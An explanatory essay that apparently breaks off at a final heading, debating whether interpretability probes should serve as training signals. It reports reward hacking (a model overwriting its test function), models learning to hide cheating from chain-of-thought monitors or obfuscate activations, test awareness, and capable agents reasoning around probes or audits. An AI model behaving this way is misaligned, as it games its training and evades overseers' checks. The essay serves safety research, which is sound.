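# Should interpretability probes be used as training signals? The arguments for language models, brain-like learners and highly capable agents

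## What probes are and how training can use them

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that takes an AI system's internal activity as input and outputs a score for something that activity may represent, such as that a sentence is true or that an answer is deceptive. Researchers built probes to inspect neural networks. Engineers choose how a network learns without choosing what it learns, so even they have to investigate what happens inside it.

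Developers can also use a probe's score in training, rewarding a system for internal activity that looks honest or penalising activity that looks deceptive. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls this interpretability-in-the-loop training in his essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Critics call it "the most forbidden technique", because they expect it to teach systems to hide what they are doing and to make the probe useless for inspection. Defenders reply that all training relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that a measure taken inside the system can detect things its outputs do not show. Much of this disagreement depends on how exactly the score enters training and what sort of system is being trained.

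### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result. The model then uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. A large model has thousands of them per token at every layer, and none of them is labeled.

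Researchers treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in space, and a concept as a direction in that space. A linear probe measures how far the point lies in one direction. Write h for the activations, w for a list of weights of the same length and b for a single offset. Then

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

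Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea with a model of three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when it processes text about cats. Suppose a cat probe has weights (8, 0, 3.5), which point in the same direction as those averages, and an offset of −4. For a text with the average cat activations, w·h is 6.4 + 1.225 = 7.625, and the probe's score is sigmoid(3.625), or about 0.97. For a text with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), w·h is 1.5, and the score is sigmoid(−2.5), or about 0.08. Because the second neuron's weight is zero, the probe misses anything the model stores there, including information about cats.

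*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. The assumption behind them is now called the linear representation hypothesis, and it holds for some concepts and not for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts for which researchers have found a direction, but language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. A probe may also fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%.

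### Fitting a probe and measuring how good it is

To fit a probe, researchers collect labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, run the model on each and record its activations at a chosen layer. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

A probe can learn any feature that separates the two sets of examples, even if it isn't the intended one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a set of truth probes that other researchers had fitted to sentences like "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences ("Penguins cannot fly"), accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Including other negated sentences in the fitting data did not fix the problem, so the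 probes had not learned to detect truth.

A large enough probe can also fit pure noise. As a control, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers fit a second probe to the same examples with random labels, then subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. If the real probe scores 95% and the random one 90%, the result comes more from the probe's flexibility than from the model. This is one reason researchers prefer simple linear probes to more elaborate ones.

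A fitted probe still needs a threshold above which its score counts as an alarm. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 90 of those along with 45 of the 900 honest ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%, but 45 of its 135 alarms are false. If each alarm carries a penalty, a third of the penalties are for honest answers. Overall accuracy obscures this problem because most of the answers are honest. The probe's accuracy is 94.5%, but a probe that never raised an alarm would still score 90%.

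A lower threshold flags more real cases and more innocent ones. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds and is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. For example, if three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe scores innocent cases above real ones more often than the reverse.

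In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and passed 90% on versions trained for reasoning. The team also removed each direction it found and searched again, which revealed about 20 directions that encode deception in one model and nearly 100 in others. Relying on a single probe is therefore risky because it covers only one of these directions, but if that probe stops working, the other directions can be used to build a replacement.

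### How language models learn

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a large amount of text. A number called the loss measures how wrong its predictions are, and a calculation called the gradient gives the small change to each of the network's weights that would reduce the loss. Training applies these changes and repeats the process many times.

Developers then turn to reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers, and something (human raters, a second model, a set of software tests) assigns each one a reward. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text, the chain of thought, is part of the output that training adjusts. The usual methods are policy gradients, which make sampled outputs more or less likely in proportion to their reward. For several answers yᵢ to a prompt x, with rewards rᵢ and average reward r̄, the weights move in the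 direction

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer and ∇ stands for the gradient. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less so. The reward appears only as a multiplier. Nothing in the formula indicates what a better answer would look like, so a better answer has to turn up among the samples before training can reinforce it.

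Training sometimes teaches a model to reward hack, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to require. *Steering RL Training* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems, and left a loophole that let the model's code overwrite the function that tested it. Nobody prompted the model to cheat, and before training it tried to do so this way in 0.09% of answers. It found the loophole within about 100 training steps, and by the end of training it exploited it in 79% of its answers on the evaluation problems.

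A common restraint is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. For a single sampled answer the penalty is β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give the answer, and β sets the penalty's strength. If the reference model gave an answer a probability of 0.01 and the trained model now gives it 0.2, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.3 from the reward. This discourages outputs that the reference model would hardly ever produce, which tend to include contrived ones.

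### Ways to use internals in training

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, listed the main options in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026).

- Developers can add the probe's score to the loss. The probe is just a formula in h, so the gradient runs back through it into the weights that produce h. Each training step then carries exact information about which activations to change in order to lower the score. With the cat probe above, it would push down the first and third numbers and leave the second alone.
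- They can put the score into the reward instead. The model produces an answer, the probe scores the activations, and a high score costs the answer some reward. That makes the whole answer less likely in future, but no gradient passes through the probe.
- They can alter the activations while the model trains. One method adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that strengthens or weakens a concept. Another removes a concept's direction: with the cat direction gone, (0.8, 0.6, 0.35) becomes (0, 0.6, 0). The probe here supplies a direction rather than a score.
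- They can do any of these and refit the probe at intervals, for example every 100 steps.

Nanda worries more about refitting than about the rest. He suspects that refitting a probe as the concept's representation changes, though it probably gives a better training signal, also produces models whose representations no probe can easily find. After training against a frozen probe, he thinks, one can probably just fit a new one. He offers this as a guess that somebody should test. A commenter on the essay asked why the next change should be any different if a fresh linear probe could still find the concept after the first. Nanda replied that every refit adds to the pressure against having readable representations at all.

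In another variant of probe-based rewards, the company Goodfire uses probe scores as the reward when it trains a model to correct or retract its own false claims. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) explains that these probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the text that the trained model has written. Changes in the trained model's activations therefore cannot affect the score unless they change the text. In the discussion under Nanda's essay, one participant remarked that a standard reward model, which learns to predict human ratings, is already more or less a linear probe on a network's last layer.

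Training can also use a probe to discard answers. *Steering RL Training* compares this method, called screening, with penalizing the answers a probe flags as cheating. The penalty subtracts as much reward as a correct solution earns, to discourage cheating. Screening leaves flagged answers out of the update, so the model learns nothing from them.

Developers can instead discard entire models. They train a model without any probe in the training loop, audit it at the end and start again if it fails. *How interpretability can be impactful* examines this procedure at length. A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), an essay in favour of probe-based rewards, gives an example. Suppose each training run yields an aligned model with probability 0.5, a misaligned model that the audit catches with probability 0.4, and a misaligned model that the audit misses with probability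 0.1. If developers repeat the process until a model passes, that model is aligned with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, and misaligned with probability about 17%. The audit doesn't change the five-to-one ratio of aligned to misaligned models among those that pass. The process takes about 1.7 training runs on average, which is expensive for frontier models. If most runs produce misaligned models, it may cost more than any company will pay.

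Another commenter on the same essay suggests a milder approach, in which developers monitor a probe for reward hacking during training. When its readings rise, they stop training, find and repair the faulty task where the model learned to cheat, and rewind to an earlier point. The readings still influence the weights, but only through the people who fix the tasks.

### Representing a concept and holding a belief

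A high score on a deception probe indicates that the activations carry information about deception, but the model may not be deceiving anyone. A model has to represent lies to summarise a spy novel accurately or to warn a user about a fraudulent email.

Beliefs raise the same problem. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes that use the activations of the model Mistral-7B-Instruct to estimate what a given agent believes. Suppose that, in a story, Maria puts the milk in the fridge and leaves, and her brother then moves it to the table. A model that follows the story represents "the milk is in the fridge" as Maria's belief while treating it as false. With a carelessly fitted probe, researchers could easily mistake her belief for the model's own. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes the two by what makes each correct. A belief is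 incorrect if it is false, but a representation of Maria's false belief is correct if it accurately captures what she believes.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on questions whose answers we would expect the model to know. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation do not both come out true, and uniform, so that the same probe works for cities and for arithmetic. The model must also use it to produce its output. Most probes have trouble with this last requirement because fitting a probe does not test it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test for use, researchers have to remove or reverse the direction the probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Unchanged behaviour proves little,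 because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Astral Codex Ten summarises an experiment of this type that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Mythos. A probe indicated that in 8–17% of cases the model represented that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed that representation, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, so the representation evidently affected the model's behaviour. Nobody could tell how much of the model's awareness the suppression had removed.

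In a second experiment on the same model, researchers blocked internal features for security risks and unsafe code that had been active while the model took reckless actions. The model became more reckless, apparently because it had been using those features to recognise risks and hold back. Anyone who mistook these representations of risk for bad intent and trained against them would have been training the model to be less cautious.

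Intentions are harder to probe for than beliefs. Researchers can check a belief probe against the facts, at least on questions where the model presumably knows them, but they have no comparable set of correct answers for what a model is trying to do. They also can't infer a model's intentions from its beliefs, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, true beliefs are just as useful to a model that is trying to deceive as to one that tells the truth. Researchers mostly have to stage examples of deception, fit a probe to them, and hope that it also detects deception they didn't stage.

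### Three kinds of system

Today's language models are the obvious case, and the only one of the three that people can experiment on. Training that improves a model's behaviour can also alter the activations that a probe takes as input, because the network doesn't have separate parts for beliefs and goals. If a probe stops detecting misbehaviour, the model may therefore have stopped misbehaving, or it may now represent its misbehaviour differently. Experiments are needed to find out how often each happens, and the answer may well depend on which of the methods above the developers choose.

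Byrnes describes a different design, based on a simplified picture of the human brain. A brain-like learner acquires beliefs from prediction errors and, separately, desires from reward. A probe could then read the beliefs and contribute to the reward, without the reward directly changing the beliefs it reads. Byrnes agrees with the critics that straightforward training on probes is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He thinks this separation avoids the most obvious way that training on probes could fail, but he leaves open whether the approach would work. His case rests on an argument about architecture and an analogy with human compassion, so how convincing readers find it will depend a good deal on whether they expect future AI to be brain-like.

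Highly capable agents are hypothetical systems that plan better than the people who oversee them and may know how those people train and inspect them. Such an agent might work out a way around a probe by reasoning, whereas a weaker system can only arrive at one through training, by a gradient or a lucky sample. *How interpretability can be impactful* argues that a deceptive model could infer that an audit was coming before it had ever faced one, and that using interpretability tools in the loss would give it information about how they work. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* concedes that its argument for probe-based rewards probably fails against a superintelligence that actively reasons about how to subvert the probe. It still argues that subverting the probe would be very hard, comparing the task to beating a lie detector that was fitted to scans of your own brain and was right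 99.9% of the time.

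## The case for keeping probes out of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the objection in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that when developers optimise a system against a detector of unaligned thoughts, they select partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

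By saying "partly", Yudkowsky concedes that such training can do some good. But the detector's score falls both when a system's thoughts improve and when its bad thoughts become harder to detect, so developers can't use the score to tell how much of each they got. Elsewhere on the list, he argues that overseers can't rely on a system's behaviour to find out what it wants either, because a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive them. He also has modest hopes for looking inside. He argues that learning a medium-strength system is planning to kill people would not enable anyone to build a stronger system that isn't.

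Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the objection into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). He argued that developers should train a system only on its output, never on the method that produced the output or the technique used to inspect that method, because they rely on that technique to detect misbehavior. The rule covers a model's chain of thought as well as its activations. Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained against a chain-of-thought monitor learned to cheat without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

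He reads the rule strictly and holds that any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model applies some pressure to evade the monitor. Suppose a probe reveals that a model cheats on 30 of 1,000 programming tasks, and engineers repair those 30. No probe score enters the reward, but any loopholes the probe missed are still in the training set and still earn reward, so further training may favour the kinds of cheating the probe can't detect. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility about their own repairs and said they had not yet found evidence of it.

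Nobody could follow the rule literally, because readings that never influence a decision are useless. Mowshowitz seems to accept this, since he also calls the optimisation pressure available from T precious and tells developers to use it wisely. If so, the rule limits how much pressure developers apply and when, and a probe in the loss or the reward applies it at every training step.

### The argument step by step

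The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe is an imperfect proxy, so some misbehaviour does not raise its score.
2. Training on a probe favours whatever lowers its score.
3. Hidden misbehaviour lowers the score as well as good behaviour does.
4. A low score after training is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour.

Hardly anyone disputes that probes are imperfect. A perfect probe's score would have to rise with every form of the misbehaviour, but a linear probe measures only one of the many directions in which a model can encode deception.

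Training favours lower probe scores by construction when the gradient passes through the probe. This is less certain when the score enters only the reward, because cheating that is hidden from the probe must first appear among the sampled answers, and a strong KL penalty makes that less likely. Developers could in principle keep the training pressure too weak to teach the model to hide cheating, but it might then be too weak to improve behaviour.

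The argument depends mostly on the premise about hidden misbehaviour. If good behaviour and hidden misbehaviour get the same score from the probe, the probe doesn't favour either, and something else determines which one the model learns. Scott Alexander explains in *The Story So Far* (2026) why this is often the reward for the task itself. A model predicts text about cats better if it can represent cats. If developers penalise activations that point in the cat direction, the model can avoid the penalty and still predict well by storing "cat" somewhere else. In the earlier example with three neurons, it could use the second neuron, which the cat probe ignores.

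When a model is trained against a probe that detects cheating, the task reward can make hidden cheating its best option. Suppose a passing solution earns 1 point, honest attempts pass 40% of the time, cheating always passes, and a probe alarm subtracts 1 point. Cheating that the probe detects then earns 0, honest work earns 0.4 on average, and cheating hidden from the probe earns 1. A model that cheats openly would therefore gain more reward by learning to hide it than by becoming honest.

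The premise fails if the disadvantages of hiding outweigh the benefits. In this example, hidden cheating would have no advantage if honest attempts always passed. The premise could also fail if hiding is so hard to learn that training settles on honesty first. Mowshowitz himself says that a model under a little pressure avoids getting caught by not cheating, and that it learns to fool the monitor only under much more pressure, because that solution is harder to find. He concludes that developers should avoid this kind of training entirely. Someone more optimistic could conclude that developers should stop early, but they would need a way to know when to stop, and the monitor they are training on is a poor guide.

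Researchers at DeepMind disagreed about this step when Yudkowsky published it. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects comments from eight members of the team. One agreed and called it an important point to be careful about. Another mostly agreed but found it misleading, because Yudkowsky's wording suggests that developers will definitely get the deceptive model, when it is unclear whether they will get that one or the aligned one. A third wasn't sure how much of an issue it would be in practice. The team proposed experiments to test how much training selects against interpretability as systems become more capable. That seems the right response, because Yudkowsky uses the word "partly" twice without estimating how large either part is.

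### Training on a detector or filtering by it

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises an argument in which the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott compares two ways of using the same detector. In his example, developers have a list of training ideas, most of them bad, so a training run produces an aligned model only 10% of the time. Their detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

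Suppose they keep the test out of training and use it only to discard finished models, trying another idea from the list after each failure. The probability that a model which passes is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%.

Now suppose the training loss also penalizes failing the test, and the test is easy to evade. Misaligned models that would have failed now pass. Since nearly every model passes, passing provides almost no information, and the probability that a model is aligned stays at about 10%.

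MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence into French. The first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster that announces the sentence and the prize, and the first person to walk past gets the translation from a chatbot. Both use the same test, but Bob's candidates had a chance to adapt to it.

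The 50% follows from the numbers by Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgement about what training would do. It depends on MacDermott's assumption that for every misaligned model that fails the test, there is an equally misaligned model with only slightly different weights that passes. A small adjustment is then enough to satisfy the penalty without making the model aligned. Anyone who doubts that such a model always exists can reject the 10% but still accept the 50%. The assumption is a version of the earlier premise about hidden misbehaviour, expressed in terms of weights.

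Bayes' rule also shows what it would take for training to come out ahead. In terms of odds (a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9),

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

With the test kept out of training, the last ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Training on the test pushes the ratio towards 1, but it may also raise the odds before the test by making some models aligned. If it aligns a fraction f of the misaligned runs and teaches the rest to evade the test, the share of aligned models is 0.1 + 0.9f. That matches the 50% from filtering when f is 4/9, or about 44%. By these numbers, developers should train on the test if doing so aligns more than 44% of the misaligned runs. But they can't use the test to measure f, because the newly aligned models and the evasive ones all pass.

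With these numbers, 18% of runs pass, so getting one that passes takes 5.6 runs on average. Filtering also requires a decent test and a decent list. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of runs gave an aligned model, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, filtering would raise the probability of alignment to 2%.

Under MacDermott's assumptions, the model that finally passes is aligned with probability 50% however many times developers repeat the process, provided each run has an independent 10% chance of producing an aligned model. But the same people think up all the ideas, and the ideas may well succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case 20% of runs give an aligned model, and an even chance that it is too hard for anything on the list to work. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the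 first attempt is still aligned with probability 50%. But developers who keep going until something passes will end up with a model even if alignment is too hard, and in that case the model is certainly misaligned. Averaged over both cases, the probability that their final model is aligned drops to about 35%. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the probability for that model is about 19%, because ten failures are evidence that none of the ideas work.

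Repeated testing does more damage if developers learn from the results. A team that studies why each model failed and adjusts the next run is slowly searching for models that pass. It may fix the real problem, or it may find by trial and error what the test misses. Machine learning researchers face the same risk when they repeatedly tune a system against one validation set, the data they hold back to check it. In practice they overfit to such sets much less than to training data, since a few dozen human decisions carry far less information than millions of gradient steps. So filtering still fits models to the probe much less than training does, even when it is no longer pure random sampling.

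### Why a detector has to stay out of training

The practical recommendation is to keep a held-out detector, which developers don't use in training and can therefore use to check the result. Bronson Schoen gave a version of this argument in a comment on Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. A model's activations produce its chain of thought, which leads to its behaviour. Developers who train on behaviour can check the result at two earlier stages, the chain of thought and the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may simply have obfuscated its activations, and there is no earlier stage to check.

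This explains why Mowshowitz can accept training on outputs, even though they are also an imperfect proxy. Developers have to train on something, and training on outputs leaves them with ways to check what the outputs conceal. By the same reasoning, training on one probe does less harm if developers have another detector that works independently of it.

It is easy to underestimate how independent the second detector has to be. Using MacDermott's numbers again, suppose that training on one probe raises the share of aligned runs from 10% to 30%. If developers then filter with a second detector that still passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 79% probability of being aligned, compared with 50% from filtering alone. But if some of what the model learned in order to evade the probe also works on the second detector, so that half of the misaligned models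 pass, the probability drops to 44%, which is worse than not training on any detector.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts this point but draws the more moderate conclusion that developers should use some detectors for training and keep others for evaluation. The value of this split depends on how much the two groups' failures overlap. A second linear probe fitted to the same examples at the same layer probably shares many of the first one's blind spots. A detector that works on a different principle may share fewer, but researchers can't determine the overlap from the detectors' designs. They would have to train against one detector and measure how much worse the others become at finding the remaining misbehaviour.

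Defenders of training on probes reply that developers can often restore a probe by refitting it. In November 2026 Goodfire published a method that penalises models for internal signs of cheating. In a TIME article about the method, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Harry Booth writes that training on internal signals is taboo among some researchers because they fear losing the ability to monitor models. Thomas Fel of Goodfire told Booth that penalising a pattern can change it without destroying it. In the company's experiments, recalibrating the probe could make the pattern detectable again, and where that failed, more sophisticated statistical tools could detect signals that simpler probes missed.

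This weakens the objection for misbehaviour that researchers can identify by other means. Goodfire gave its models access to a file of answers and told them not to open it, so the researchers could tell which models had cheated and use those cases to refit a probe. They would have no such labels for an intention that a model never acts on during testing, which is the kind people most want to detect. If developers also put the refitted probe back into training, they renew the pressure on the model to evade it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned about training against a static monitor, and Mowshowitz replied that a monitor that changes during training should have essentially the same effect.

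### Wentworth's wider objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to training against detectors of bad outputs as well, including the human ratings that developers use to train today's language models. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he writes that engineers normally make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that training on human feedback makes problems harder to see.

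His analogy is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard improves while customers still have the same problems, and the product gets worse over time because nobody notices new faults. Human feedback can have the same effect on AI. People once trained a neural network to grasp a ball, and it learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, which looked like success to a human observer. This can happen even if the system is neither capable nor scheming, because training selects for mistakes that raters systematically overlook.

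Wentworth therefore calls reinforcement learning from human feedback uniquely terrible among alignment schemes, since it is the only one he knows of that makes problems less visible. He considers the objection that this proves too much, because real organisations create incentives like the executive's all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that these organisations do hide problems at every level, that the public often finds out only after a disaster, and that humanity has survived because wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century capabilities.

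A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth had set up a false choice between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. The commenter argued that training on feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it could move the world from just below the threshold for survival to just above it. Wentworth replied that companies will train away easily noticed problems anyway, because customers complain about them, so alignment researchers add nothing by working on such methods. He also put the probability that iterative design fails to align highly capable AI close to 1. Readers who don't share that estimate have much less reason to accept his conclusion.

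The analogy depends on bugs being quicker to hide than to fix. A developer can delete an error message in a minute, while fixing the underlying bug might take a week, so the executive's scheme mostly leads developers to delete messages. If fixing bugs were quicker than hiding them, the same scheme would work well. Training a neural network could likewise hide misbehaviour or remove it, and the analogy doesn't show which of these changes training would find first.

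Wentworth's alternative is to understand networks well enough to write a goal directly into them, without relying on a training signal that they could satisfy in the wrong way. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he had become more pessimistic by 2025 about researchers reaching that level of understanding. The essay considers the approach intractable and adds that if a system keeps learning after researchers write in the goal, later weight changes could undo it.

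### Who has to prove what

One objection is that the same standard would also rule out ordinary training. Human ratings are an imperfect proxy, since training rewards whatever satisfies the raters, and a misleading answer can satisfy them as well as a good one. Nanda calls the special suspicion of internals an isolated demand for rigour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that training on human ratings has worked moderately well so far. Current models are helpful and honest in most contexts, though they still cheat on some tasks and oversell unfinished work.

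Wentworth can accept the comparison because he also condemns ordinary training. Anyone who accepts ordinary training, however, cannot object to training on probes on the grounds that developers should never train on an imperfect proxy. The comparison does not refute Schoen's version of the objection, which allows training on human ratings because developers can still check the model by other means. On that version, whether training on probes is acceptable depends on what other checks would remain, which could change as researchers invent new detectors or find that old ones don't work.

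Schoen also expects companies to adopt any training method that is useful enough unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. He thinks they will assume that it might not, without testing the assumption. He calls this an unreasonable and inverted burden of proof. He particularly fears a method that seems to solve reward hacking by training against an internal detector, when no one has a second detector they are confident the training didn't compromise.

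His evidence comes from the chain of thought. He writes that Anthropic at first optimised its models' chains of thought, and that OpenAI had to write a whole paper to argue that this leads to obfuscation. He adds that OpenAI still uses deliberative alignment, which teaches models to reason about written safety rules, without having shown that it avoids the problem. That last example is weaker than it looks because, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes, the judge that assigned rewards in the original version did not see the reasoning. The method does, however, train models to imitate chains of thought that discuss the rules.

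Companies can also break such a rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident of its kind. Anthropic had a policy against such training, so this is evidence of carelessness and doesn't support Schoen's claim about motives. It does suggest that a company that built probes into its training system for one approved purpose might fail to confine them to that purpose.

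Mowshowitz argues that developers also have an incentive to train against a monitor, because doing so makes a model look better at once, while much of the long-term harm falls on other people. Nanda is less worried about early adoption. He thinks leading companies would use internals in training only for a major gain, because adding them to highly optimised training systems would be a nuisance. A commenter disagreed and estimated that the changes would take a few days. Nanda conceded that adding a probe score to the reward would be easier than the other methods, but still expected companies to resist the added complexity.

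Nanda answers that other researchers could easily run the experiments that reveal obfuscation, even if the company selling a method never did. He adds that obfuscation alone would not rule a method out. Critics would also have to show either that the method had failed at its job and broken the evaluations, or that the interpretability tools it broke were important. He thinks researchers have not yet shown that importance for most uses of internals, whereas anyone can read a chain of thought and see its value. Schoen would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the method, so the two standards give opposite answers until someone does the experiments. If a company trains on a probe and its only other detectors are untested, Schoen would have it stop, while by Nanda's standard it does not yet have a sufficient reason to.

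## The case for training on probes

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda defends research on training with model internals, but he doesn't defend applying it to frontier models, the most capable systems that the leading companies build. He writes that he doesn't know whether that would do more good than harm. Other supporters go further. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, posted in March 2026 under the name williawa, predicts that developers will have to use model internals in training to align models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, from April, tentatively concludes that developers should train on some detectors of misbehaviour, but leaves open whether these need to include probes.

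The claim about research is easier to defend. Besides his guess about refitting a frozen probe, Nanda would like researchers to test whether training on a probe also breaks quite different inspection tools, and how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it. They can test all of this on small models, and several groups, including his own, have already worked on using model internals in training. Nanda thinks even someone who cared only about performance would probably produce results useful for safety.

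The main objection is that research may give companies a method before anyone knows its downsides. A higher test score shows the gain in performance immediately, but people will notice that a detector has stopped working only if they look for misbehaviour it would have caught. This seems a better argument about how to do the research than about whether to do it. Bronson Schoen is worried by the lack of evidence about these downsides, and researchers can supply it by measuring what their method does to other detectors and publishing that along with the gains.

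Nanda also thinks the risk depends on what developers use the method for. He is relaxed about uses that matter less for alignment, such as training a model to adapt to a user's language and culture, or to stop filling its code with needless error handling. He is more concerned about training against reward hacking, because that might damage researchers' ability to detect deception in general.

### Goals that are hard to specify from behaviour

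Training on behaviour can reward only differences that appear in behaviour. Suppose two models both refuse to falsify a result. One would refuse in any circumstances, and the other refuses because it has worked out that it is being tested. They give the same answers in every test and earn the same rewards, so more training of this kind does not favour the first model. But their activations may differ. Nanda gives similar examples of goals that may be easier to specify from internals: whether a model acted for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was training or watching it.

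Williawa uses the same point to criticize current methods in general, arguing that rewarding good outputs doesn't guarantee a good process behind them, since a capable model with bad aims would produce good outputs too.

But a probe for whether a model acts for the right reasons is hard to train because of the shortage of labelled intentions described earlier, and Nanda admits that there is no lie detector he trusts. A probe for "this is a test" is easier to fit, since experimenters can control whether a prompt looks like a test. Penalising its score would still be a poor way to use it, because a model could lower the score by failing to notice tests, without changing what it would do when unobserved.

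Removing that direction from the activations during training looks more promising. Training would then reward what the model does when it doesn't recognise the test. The difficulty is that when Anthropic suppressed the same kind of representation in Claude Mythos, nobody could tell how much of the model's awareness was left.

### Whether internals differ from other proxies

Nanda describes a convention among developers, who train freely on behaviour, try not to train on the chain of thought and mostly ignore internals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends part of this convention, advising companies not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal. Nanda sees no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be acceptable and training on internals forbidden. He thinks the answer depends on facts that researchers have yet to establish.

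Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, partly agrees. Commenting on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he points out that good behaviour in training is only a proxy for good behaviour in high-stakes use, so he sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on monitors. His only condition is that developers keep some test, preferably the chain of thought, out of training. They must also avoid training on anything remotely similar to it.

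As described in the previous section, Schoen replied to Nanda that internals are the last place left to look once developers have trained on everything else. Nanda answers that developers have many tools for studying internals. If linear probes stop working, non-linear ones may still work, and if all probes stop working, developers may still have activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Training on a probe for one concept may also leave probes for other concepts intact. He concedes that all of this might be fragile.

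*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training on outputs alone can lead a model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning, partly because a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may also learn to produce safe-looking thoughts. This supports Nanda's view that the conventional line is less principled than it looks, since training on outputs can also damage a check that developers meant to preserve. But it weakens his answer to Schoen. If training on outputs can make the chain of thought less reliable, training on a linear probe might do the same to an activation oracle. Supporters of training on probes therefore need to show that a specific detector will still work afterwards.

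### The easiest path

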